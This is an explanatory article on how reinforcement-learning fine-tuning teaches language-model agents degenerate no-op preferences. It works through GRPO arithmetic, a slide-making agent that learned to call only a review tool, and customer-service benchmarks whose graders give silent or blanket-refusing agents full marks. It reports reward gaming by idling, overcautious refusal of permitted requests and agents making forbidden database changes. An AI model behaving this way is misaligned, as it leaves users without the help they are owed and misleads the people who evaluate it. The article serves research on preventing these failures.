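# Preventing degenerate no-op preferences in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language model agents

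## What a no-op preference is and how reinforcement learning produces one

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models have used it at scale since InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this further stage is needed because feedback in practical tasks is late and coarse. For example, a test suite may return only a pass or a fail, without showing which tokens contributed to the result.

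Much of this training is now done on agents, which are language models that act over several turns, for instance by calling tools, and see the results. Some agents learn during training to do very little. They repeat a harmless tool call, return a draft unchanged or refuse every question.

A no-op, short for "no operation", is an action that leaves the task unchanged. Waiting, rereading, resubmitting the same answer, refusing and abstaining (answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer) can all be no-ops. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mechanical test in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It counts a correctly formatted action as a no-op if the simulator replies "Nothing happens". Most settings give no such reply, which makes no-ops harder to identify. Rereading a file, for example, may waste a turn or be a sensible check.

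An agent has a degenerate no-op preference when training has taught it to do nothing, or to take steps that change nothing, where acting would serve the task better. For example, training might teach an agent that handles returns for an online shop to look up an order twice, thank the customer for waiting and close the conversation without issuing a refund the shop owes. Warranted inaction is doing nothing, asking or refusing where that is the correct response. If the return window has closed and the shop's policy forbids the refund, the agent should refuse. The shop's records would look the same in both cases.

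Agents also sometimes act when they should not. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, cite an evaluation of fourteen models over eighteen months in which acting without required authorization was among the most persistent reliability gaps. A fix for no-op preferences must therefore leave the agent able to do nothing. They say an agent should pause when it lacks a required piece of information (such as which Sarah gets the bonus, and how much), when it cannot confirm the state that its next step depends on, or when nobody has approved a step with large consequences.

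### The training loop

The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a given prompt, each training step samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, from the policy and gives each one a score, called the reward. It then updates the model's weights to make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable, and the next step samples from the updated policy.

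Reinforcement learning aims to maximize expected reward, the sum over all possible rollouts of each rollout's probability times its reward. Nobody can compute that sum, so *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard alternative, the policy gradient. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the weights equals the average, over sampled rollouts, of the rollout's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. The environment's transition probabilities do not appear in this average because the weights do not affect them. The trainer can therefore sample rollouts and raise each token's log-probability in proportion to the reward that followed.

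Updates based on raw rewards are noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline from each reward. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a rollout scored than the baseline. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and so cannot all rise together.

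Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from other rollouts for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the rollout receives this one number. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but this example uses four so that the calculation can be done by hand. The refund agent earns 1 for a correct refund, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for leaving the records alone. In this case, the shop owes the money.

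| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the correct refund | 1 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Refunds the wrong order | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Rereads the order and stops | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The mean reward is −0.25. The squared differences from the mean average 0.6875, so the standard deviation is 0.83. The idle rollout achieved nothing, but its advantage is positive because its reward of 0 is above the group mean. The three rollouts that acted have an average advantage of −0.10. One update on this group makes both the correct refund and idling more likely.

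Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten does not change the advantages. It also magnifies small differences when they are the only ones in the group, which can reinforce passivity. If three rollouts fail and receive a reward of 0, while an idle one receives 0.01 for tidy formatting, the idle rollout's advantage is 1.73, the same as a single success with a reward of 1 would get among three zeros.

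The GRPO objective also includes a KL anchor, a penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Older methods subtracted this penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* put it directly into the training loss, with a weight of 0.04, which keeps it out of the advantage. Because the anchor resists drift from the starting model, it discourages idleness if that model was active but helps preserve idleness if the model was already idle. Some recent training runs omit the anchor.

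### When doing nothing pays

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, pays r on success and costs c on failure, while a no-op pays b for certain. Acting is the better choice only if

p·r − (1−p)·c > b

or, solved for p, only if p > (b + c)/(r + c).

With r = 1, c = 1 and b = 0, acting is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. In the group of four, only one of the three attempts succeeded, so idling earned more on average than acting. Raising the failure penalty c to 3 increases the required success rate to three quarters. In the same group, it also raises the idle rollout's advantage from 0.30 to 0.70 and lowers the correct refund's from 1.51 to 1.26. Tripling the penalty to encourage more careful refunds therefore also more than doubles the reinforcement for issuing none.

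At the other extreme, when c and b are both zero, any chance of success justifies an attempt. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian find roughly this arrangement in benchmarks that score only task completion, where a wrong guess carries no penalty and a question uses up turns, so guessing scores at least as well as asking.

The inequality is crude because it treats p as a single, fixed number. An agent faces easy and hard cases, and ideally it would act on those above the threshold and hold back on the rest. That would be warranted inaction, provided that r, c and b reflect what successes, failures and delays are worth to the agent's users. (The same comparison is known as Chow's threshold when applied to a classifier that may decline to answer. Similarly, proper scoring rules give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports probabilities honestly.) Training is also meant to raise p, which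 the inequality ignores.

### Three routes to passivity

An agent can become passive because inaction earns more reward than acting. It can also become passive when acting would eventually earn more, if it settles on inaction before it becomes competent. A third cause is that training credits a useful action to the wrong turn or the wrong agent. These causes produce similar behavior but need different fixes.

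When the reward itself favours inaction, more training makes the problem worse, because a better optimizer finds the no-op sooner. The fault is often something missing from the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that tends to drift into searching too much, because extra searches occasionally help and rarely hurt its other scores. Its remedy is a penalty for wasted searches, and it advises designers to ask, for each part of a reward, what bad behaviour would go unpenalized without it. But a search penalty can also favour inaction. Suppose that a designer subtracts 0.1 for every search, useful or not, and that the task takes five. Success now earns 0.5 and failure −1.5, while an idle attempt still gets 0. The success rate above which acting beats idling rises from one half to three quarters, just as if the designer had tripled the penalty for failure.

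Premature settling can happen without such a mistake. Suppose an untrained agent succeeds in one of twenty attempts and with practice would succeed in four of five. With r = c = 1 and b = 0, acting is better than idling when the success rate is above one half, so acting is worse at first but would be better after practice. In a typical early group of three failures and one idle rollout, GRPO gives the idle rollout an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Idling becomes more common, and the successes that could have corrected this become rarer. In groups of eight, about 19% contain a success if four rollouts act, but only 5% do if one acts. Once all eight are idle, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes no gradient.

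A group of attempts that all succeed also provides no training signal, because the rewards are equal. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes training an agent to leave a room within four to seven steps. The games in the agent's earlier training data allowed twenty steps, but with that limit every attempt could have succeeded, and no group would have provided a signal. Groups with equal rewards are common in practice. In preliminary ALFWorld runs by Zhu and colleagues, all rollouts had the same outcome in 59–64% of groups.

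Removing the penalty for failure stops the early push towards idling, but it does not by itself make the agent succeed. The agent also needs easier tasks, a better starting point or rewards along the way. Adding intermediate or auxiliary rewards to the reward for the final outcome is called reward shaping. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, so it may help an agent that rarely succeeds. It cannot help if the best policy under the reward is to do nothing.

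Misplaced credit can keep an agent passive even when its reward is sound and its attempts often succeed. GRPO applies a single advantage to every turn of a rollout. If the refund agent checks the order correctly and then enters the wrong amount, the update suppresses the check as strongly as the error. If it rereads the order five times and then issues the right refund, the update reinforces all five rereadings. These errors should average out over enough rollouts, since useful actions appear more often in successful ones, but long tasks need many more rollouts. The problem also arises when two agents share a score, because an idle agent gets the same credit as a partner that finishes the job.

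Many training set-ups apply a small penalty to invalid actions, which the environment cannot parse or rejects, but this misses most no-ops because they are usually valid. *PGPO* (2026) reports that invalid actions made up only 0.33% of actions in its ALFWorld training data, and 0.04% over the last thirty training steps. According to the paper, the penalty also gives no credit for progress among the valid actions of a failed attempt. Zhu and colleagues measured how negative credit was distributed across the steps of failed attempts. GRPO assigned no-ops 0.48 times what they would have received if the credit had been spread evenly over all steps, while the researchers' own method assigned them 3.67 times the even share. Their method has the model name the faulty steps in its finished attempts, checks each claim against a quotation from the step, and sets the penalty for each kind of error from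 observed outcomes. The model trained this way solved 91.0% of unseen tasks, against 71.6% for GRPO from the same starting checkpoint, though these are single training runs that differ in more than how they assign credit.

A simpler method is to penalize the agent directly for making no progress. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a fixed penalty whenever an action returns an observation that the agent has already seen in the same episode. If all failed actions return the same message and leave the state unchanged, the penalty applies to every failed action after the first, and the agent loses no information by avoiding those actions. These assumptions hold well enough in a text game, but the penalty would also apply to an agent that rightly keeps checking whether a slow process has finished.

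In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) train a policy to edit a file of written instructions for a second, fixed agent. One of the policy's five actions, NOOP, leaves the file unchanged and is meant for evidence that adds nothing. When the reward for each action was the second agent's subsequent score, NOOP came to dominate. In terms of the inequality, b was then the score that the second agent could already reach, which an edit might lower. Shen and colleagues themselves point to weak credit assignment, since the score mixes the edit's contribution with the second agent's own ability. Their replacement reward compares the second agent's scores on the same query under the old and new files. An edit earns 1 only if the score rises, and NOOP earns 1 only if no other edit sampled at that point raised it.

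With the comparison reward, NOOP made up 11.5% of the valid choices, and success on a set of spreadsheet tasks was 27.5%, compared with 17.0% under the direct score. Forbidding NOOP in the same experiment raised success slightly under the direct score, from 17.0% to 19.0%, but lowered it under the comparison reward, from 27.5% to 22.0%. That 5.5-point drop was well beyond the 0.76-point standard deviation of three repeated runs of the full method.

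## A slide-making agent that only reviewed its empty deck

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a language model to make business presentations, but the resulting model made none. The agent receives a brief, such as a ten-slide funding pitch for venture capitalists, and has up to 35 turns to research the topic, write an outline, generate and revise slides, and finalize the deck. One of its fourteen tools, review_deck, gives information about the deck without changing it. After each call, the agent can see whether the call succeeded, how many slides exist and how many turns remain.

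The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight coding model with about 7.6 billion parameters, using GRPO with two rollouts per prompt and no KL anchor. They trained about 0.5% of the parameters. They took the training prompts from 48 presentations that Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, had made in the same environment.

Deck quality was a weighted average of six scores between 0 and 1. The scores covered structure, rendering, code design, the slides' appearance, content, and how well a language model could guess the brief from the slides alone. After 200 training steps, the agent averaged 0.724 on 48 briefs, compared with 0.544 for the untrained model and 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. By step 300, its deck quality was zero. The agent made two productive calls and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1000, it called review_deck on all 35 turns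 and made no slides, but still received a reward of 0.35.

The training reward rose the whole time:

| Training steps | Average training reward | Deck quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | 0.544 (before training) |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | 0.724 (at step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | 0 (at step 300) |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (at step 1000) |

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the wide spread of rewards around step 300 for healthy variety. When they ran the agent, they found the spread came from remnants of the untrained model's behaviour. The best rewards were exactly zero and came from successful reviews.

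### Why reviewing paid

The study describes two reward schemes. The first scores each step of an episode by the change in deck quality, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed, with a bonus of 0.1 for finalizing the deck. Since review_deck succeeds whatever state the deck is in, 35 reviews earn 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. The second scheme, used for GRPO, resets the environment, runs the model's call, and returns −2 if the output contains no valid call, −1 if the call fails, and the quality of the deck otherwise.

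Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the collapse to the 0.01 bonus, the missing KL anchor and the small groups. The bonus made reviewing a safe way to earn reward, while calls that build something can fail. The size of this advantage depends on the penalty for failure. Suppose a successful productive call gains 0.11 (0.10 for quality plus the 0.01 bonus) and a failed one loses 1.0, as in training. By the break-even formula (b + c)/(r + c), a productive call beats a review only if it succeeds more than (0.01 + 1)/(0.11 + 1) = 91% of the time.

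The gain of 0.11 is only an illustration, but it allows a comparison of possible changes to the reward:

| Reward design | Review pays | Failure costs | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and training penalty | 0.01 | 1.00 | 91% |
| No bonus for reviews | 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Reviews cost 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 86% |
| Bonus and the smaller step penalty | 0.01 | 0.02 | 23% |
| No bonus for reviews, smaller penalty | 0 | 0.02 | 15% |

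Removing the bonus for reviews has little effect while the penalty for a failed call is 1.0, but reducing that penalty to the level in the other scheme has a large effect.

The bonus may not have been part of the training reward. The published description of the GRPO reward omits it, and the highest training reward in the log is 0.000, whereas a batch of successful reviews with the bonus would have averaged 0.010. The highest and lowest rewards in the log are all multiples of one sixteenth, to rounding, as they would be if each were an average over sixteen outputs that scored exactly −2, −1 or 0. If so, no output in those batches received a positive quality score, and a productive call could at best tie with a review. A review would then be a better choice than any call with some chance of failing. This is an inference from rounded figures, and it doesn't explain why successful calls would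 have scored zero.

It does fit the improvement in the first 200 steps. The share of briefs on which the agent completed a deck rose from 70.8% to 95.8%, and the average rendering score rose from 0.708 to 0.958. This suggests that completed decks scored about 1 on rendering and the others about 0. If the unfinished decks also scored about zero on overall quality, the completed ones averaged 0.77 before training and 0.76 after. So training probably taught the agent to finish more decks, but not to make better ones. Avoiding malformed and failed calls was useful at first because those calls were stopping the untrained model from finishing. Once the agent had mostly learned to write valid calls, it could reduce its failures further by making only the call that never fails.

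### What happens in groups of two

In a group of two, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the rewards, and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is also half that gap. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. A slide with a reward of 0.11 gets the same advantage whether it is compared with a review at 0.01 or a failed call at −1. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam estimate the noise in their quality score at about 0.03, and a difference of that size produces as large an advantage as a real difference of 0.5.

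They list this loss of information among the causes of the collapse and propose groups of four to eight. But groups of two also discard the size of the failure penalty. In a pair with one review and one productive call, the productive call receives +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, provided that a successful call scores higher than a review. Training therefore favours the productive call on average once it succeeds more than half the time, a much lower threshold than 91%.

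A larger group can bring back the higher success rate that productive calls need before training favours them over reviewing. For example, a group of eight might contain one review at 0.01 and seven productive calls, of which six succeed at 0.11 and one fails at −1. The mean is −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.36. The review gets an advantage of 0.14, each success gets 0.42 and the failure gets −2.63, so the productive calls average −0.02. Training would push the agent slightly towards reviewing even though 86% of its productive calls had succeeded. Larger groups are probably still better for telling good slides from mediocre ones, but only after someone has repaired the reward.

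Groups of two offer no protection if successful productive calls score zero, as they appear to have done in the log. A review then gets an advantage of zero when paired with a success and +1 when paired with a failure, so these pairs sometimes reinforce reviewing and never penalize it. Late in training, most pairs presumably consisted of two reviews, which tie and provide no gradient. An average reward of about −0.1 means that up to a tenth of outputs still failed, and whenever a failure was paired with a review, the update reinforced reviewing again.

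### Rewards that a loop cannot collect

Reward designers have known for decades that an agent may circle through the same states to collect an intermediate reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard way to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, for example an estimate of how close the task is to completion. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

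F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, … up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every state in between, leaving only the two end terms of the sum. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total shaping reward is zero for any path that returns to its starting state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use this as the intuition for the result, saying that shaping rewards should sum to zero around any cycle.

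If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy because the policy does not affect the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts all policies' expected returns equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form will change the optimal policy in at least some environments.

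The quality differences in the slide study have the required form, with deck quality as the potential and γ = 1. If quality goes from 0 to 0.3, drops to 0.2 when the agent deletes a slide and returns to 0.3 when the agent restores it, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 0.3, and the detour earned nothing. (Strictly, the potential of the final state is not zero here, so the sum equals the quality of the final deck. The differences pay out the task reward in instalments and are not an addition to it.)

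The bonus is not a difference in potential, because such a difference depends only on the states before and after a step. A successful review and a failed edit both leave the deck unchanged and use up one turn, so they would have to receive the same bonus, but the review earns 0.01 and the failed edit loses 0.02. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam cite the 1999 theorem in support of their whole step reward, but its guarantee covers only the quality term, and the 0.35 came entirely from the bonus.

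Language models had exploited step rewards in a similar way before. Reasoning research since *DeepSeekMath* has often used a second model to score each step of a solution, and *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that raised their total by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its two remedies, the Delta mechanism, replaces each step's score with the difference between adjacent scores, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model adds. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the same idea to a search agent. After every search, a second model answers the question from the evidence gathered so far, and the search earns the resulting change in score, which is zero if the search didn't affect the score.

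Shaping of this kind cannot help when an agent's best policy is to do nothing. Suppose productive calls succeed 80% of the time. With the illustrative figures above, a productive call earns 0.8 × 0.11 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.112 on average, while a review earns 0.01. If a designer added a potential that counts finished slides, the agent would receive extra reward for each slide as it appeared and lose the same amount when the episode ended. Reviewing would still earn 0.122 more per call, and only a change to the underlying reward could reverse that.

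Even when the underlying reward is sound, potential-based shaping may do little under GRPO. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so if the final potential is zero and there is no discounting, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each rollout's reward. Subtracting the group mean then removes this term. The shaping has an effect only if the trainer assigns credit turn by turn.

The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that estimate the future reward of each action, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting from different estimates. A poor potential therefore acts like a poor initial guess. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) studied rewards for following written instructions in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The rewards were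 potential-based, so in theory they could not change which policy was best. Agents still learned more slowly when they were also rewarded for behaviour that only partly matched an instruction.

### The proposed remedies

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest a penalty or diminishing returns for read-only tools, a dominant final reward, a KL anchor and early stopping. They list these as future work and tested none of them. They also trained only one model on the full set of presentations, so their study cannot separate the causes they name.

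A penalty for read-only tools is the most direct of these, but reviewing a deck is often right. An agent that has made nine slides should be able to check them before it finalizes. If the trainer scores whole episodes, a review with a penalty of 0.02 is still worthwhile when it leads to corrections that add more than 0.02 to the reward. If the trainer scores each call separately, as the GRPO reward in this study appears to do, the later edit gets the credit for the correction and the review gets only the penalty. Training would then remove useful reviews along with useless ones.

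A gentler option is to reward each successive review less. If the nth review earned 0.01/n, 35 reviews would earn a total of 0.04 instead of 0.35. The first review would still be safer than a call that might lose 1.0, so this change too needs a smaller failure penalty. Restarting the count whenever the deck changes would also help, because reviewing a new slide can reveal something that earlier reviews could not. *StepSearch* (2025) applies this distinction to a search agent by rewarding the information gained from each search, minus a penalty for redundancy.

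Another option is to penalize long runs. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a pass-or-fail reward from software tests with a penalty that grows with each step beyond a set number. This penalizes a loop that runs to the turn limit but not ordinary checking. However, the slide agent might then finalize an empty deck at once if the environment accepts one, just as some graders of customer-service agents accept empty results.

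With a dominant final reward, finishing the deck would earn more than anything the agent can collect on the way. Over a whole episode, the step rewards already come close to this. A deck of quality 0.75, finished in 22 successful turns, would earn about 1.06, three times what 35 reviews earn. These totals apparently never affected GRPO training, because the reward scored single calls from a fresh start. Scoring complete presentations should help more than raising the weight of the final reward, though every rollout would then take 20 to 35 turns. Successes would not have been rare, since the untrained model already finished 70.8% of its decks.

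Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, tested a related remedy on agents that repair software. Their outcome reward is 10 for a working repair, 0 for one that fails the tests, −1 for submitting no changes and −2 for never submitting. The agent also earns a step reward of 0.1 for each correctly formatted call, so twenty calls cancel the penalty for never submitting. When the researchers added the outcome and step rewards together, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. They then withheld the step rewards whenever the agent submitted nothing or made no changes, and completion rose to 93.8% by step 75.

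That second agent solved 0.2% of tasks, the same as before, and changed the code in only 22.4% of them. In most of its completed tasks, it seems to have submitted nothing of substance. An empty submission scores −1 and no submission scores −2, so the outcome reward itself favours an empty submission over running out of turns. Sun and colleagues removed the reward for idle calls, but the agent largely switched to a no-op with a smaller penalty.

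A KL anchor would pull the slide agent back towards the untrained model, which did make slides. Training had no such anchor, so the only restraint was GRPO's clip, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in a single update. The agent can still drift over many updates, since an action whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with each update reaches 95% after 25 updates.

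The anchor's effectiveness depends on its weight, β. The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each action a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose reviews begin as 2% of calls and earn 0.122 more reward than productive calls, as in the example above. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, reviews would rise to about 30% of calls. With β = 0.01 they would make up nearly all calls, and with β = 0.1 they would stay below 7%. This calculation treats each call as a separate decision and ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the percentages are only a rough guide. A larger β also restrains useful changes, and in other training runs an anchor failed to stop models from learning to refuse every question.

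Early stopping would have prevented this failure, and the researchers in effect did this by selecting the checkpoint from step 200. They propose stopping when the reward plateaus, but in their log the average reward was flat at about −0.95 for the first 150 steps, so that rule could have ended the run before the agent improved. The reward levelled off again only after step 350, when the agent had already stopped making slides. Checking complete decks every 50 steps, by counting slides and measuring each tool's share of calls, would have caught the change between steps 200 and 300.

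## Customer-service graders that pay an agent for doing nothing

The slide agent earned rewards for individual calls while its deck stayed empty. An agent can also get full marks for doing nothing when the grader checks only the final result, because in some tasks the correct result is that nothing has changed. Customer service has many such tasks, since a company's rules often forbid what a customer asks for.

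Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools that read or change a database of users, orders and reservations. When the customer ends the conversation, the grader computes

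reward = database match × required text

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and the second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every string on the task's list. In one retail task, the agent must return a customer's water bottle, change nothing else, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, which the customer asked about. If a task has no list, the second factor is always 1.

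This method allows the conversation to vary and needs nobody to judge it. Yao and colleagues warn that an agent may earn a reward of 1 without succeeding. For instance, it might issue the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy.

### A refusal and a silence leave the same database

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. A good agent looks up the reservation, checks the fare against the policy and explains why it cannot give a refund. It changes nothing in the database, so the expected final database is the same as the initial one. If the task has no required text either, the agent earns 1. An agent that never replies also earns 1, as does one that tells every customer that the policy forbids the request. An agent earns 0 only if it gives in and cancels the ticket.

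Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Yao and colleagues had reported about 35% on airline tasks and 61% on retail tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o, so the agent that did nothing scored higher on airline tasks but far lower on retail.

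τ-bench also reports the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o's retail score fell from 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. The do-nothing agent's score is the same for any k, because it never varies. A measure meant to reward reliability therefore flatters inaction more as k rises.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues later replayed recorded conversations through the official reward function in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). Corrupting one database write in a successful conversation reduced the reward from 1 to 0, as did giving the customer a wrong answer. The grader detected both errors, but an empty conversation still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier study's 6% corresponds to seven tasks, and revisions to the benchmark may account for the difference.

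### Empty outputs in other graders

A related flaw came to light when Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, adapted the benchmark for Japanese. The scoring software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors. It retried them up to three times and then left the trial out of the average. Yano and colleagues counted these trials as failures instead, and also applied this change to the English version, which now has a third set of tasks about telephone support:

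| Model and domain | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, airline | 93.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, retail | 85.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, telecom | 98.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, airline | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, retail | 84.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, telecom | 82.7 | 85.1 |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with empty replies. The original scoring left these trials out of the average instead of counting them as failures, which was enough to put the model ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The corrected score of 28.7% means 43 successes. That is about 93% of 46 trials, so the original average probably left out around a hundred trials, including others with malformed calls.

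*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on another benchmark, WildClawBench. The agent was supposed to summarize a book chapter, but it stopped after reading the chapter and submitted nothing. The grader awarded full marks, even though the benchmark's own validity check marked the submission as invalid. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the scoring software and found no sign that the agent was exploiting it. They chose which WildClawBench runs to audit by looking for suspicious ones, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

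Graders that use a language model can also reward an agent for doing nothing. WebArena, a test of agents that operate websites, includes tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that its model judge accepted empty replies to them. An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

### What such a grader would teach

All these findings are about evaluation. None of the studies trained an agent on the reward it examined, so what follows about training is a calculation, not an observed result.

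On a task that an agent always passes by doing nothing, the no-op earns a reward of b = 1. A successful attempt also earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, so the break-even success rate is 100%. An agent that talks to the customer can at best tie with one that doesn't, and it risks making a change that the policy forbids. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that without added safeguards they made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations. The rate must have been higher on the tasks that called for no change, since a forbidden change can occur only there.

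Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for the non-refundable ticket. Two are silent, four explain the refusal, and two give in and cancel. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so silence and a well-explained refusal both get an advantage of 0.58, while each cancellation gets −1.73. The six rollouts that engaged with the customer have an average advantage of −0.19, so the update favours silence over engagement, even though four of the six were correct. A small penalty per turn would also make silence score higher than a good refusal.

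Tasks that require action should discourage silence, but only when some rollout succeeds. If one rollout in a group of eight is silent and the other seven each have a 5% chance of success, only 30% of groups contain a success. In the other 70%, all eight rewards are zero, so silence scores no worse than trying.

An agent often cannot tell from the customer's first message whether the policy allows the request. If it must choose between silence and engagement before it knows, engaging is better only if its success rate exceeds the average reward for silence over all tasks. This break-even rate is 38% on the original airline tasks, which GPT-4o did not reach. With the airline and retail tasks pooled, silence passes about 26 of 165, so the break-even rate drops to 16%. Current frontier models score far above both figures, so they are unlikely to fall silent on every task, though training could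 still teach them to stay silent when they recognize a forbidden request. Small models are at greater risk. For example, Qwen3.5-4B's corrected airline score of 28.7% would be below the airline break-even rate if silence passes as many of the revised tasks as it did of the originals.

Leaving empty trials out of training, as the original scoring left them out of the average, would also favour empty responses over failed attempts. A rollout that the trainer drops from its group gets no advantage, while a failed attempt gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. Lowering the probability of failed attempts leaves more probability for all other outputs, including empty responses.

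Sun and colleagues trained software-repair agents that largely switched from one no-op to an easier one, which gives some reason to expect an optimizer to find rewards for doing nothing.

### Repairing the reward

Before training starts, a developer can run a do-nothing agent through the grader and list every task it passes. This needs no calls to a language model. In their checklist for benchmark developers, Zhu and colleagues recommend including results for trivial agents, but of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included them. An agent that refuses every request is worth running too, because it may pass a grader that rejects empty output.

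Subtracting the do-nothing score from the results makes a leaderboard easier to interpret, but it doesn't fix a training reward. It lowers every rollout's reward on a given task by the same amount, and GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so the subtraction cancels out. Deleting the tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing does remove the reward for inaction. However, it may also remove most of the examples in which refusing is right, and the agent could then learn to grant whatever a customer asks.

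A better option is to reward a refusal only when there is evidence that the agent did the task. For the non-refundable ticket, the grader could require that the agent called the tool that reads the reservation and that its reply gave the reason for refusing. Both conditions can be added as factors in τ-bench's product, so that failing either makes the reward zero. But the required text must be hard to produce by accident. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the entire database, and it passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. It passed more tasks than the silent agent because a few tasks require only a short string such as "4".

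A language model could judge the explanation instead, but it should not replace the database check. In a sample of 120 conversations that Im had two people label, 11 contained a forbidden change. The database comparison failed all 11, while a model that read the transcripts passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. A stronger model passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. Using such a strict judge as an extra factor in the reward would deny reward to much good work and make silence relatively more attractive wherever silence was still rewarded.

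The evidence check should apply to refusals as well as to actions. Im also tested a safeguard in which a model checked the evidence before each database change. The summary it received left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the model rejected valid requests. In training, a faulty check that applied only to changes would lower the success rate of acting but not of refusing.

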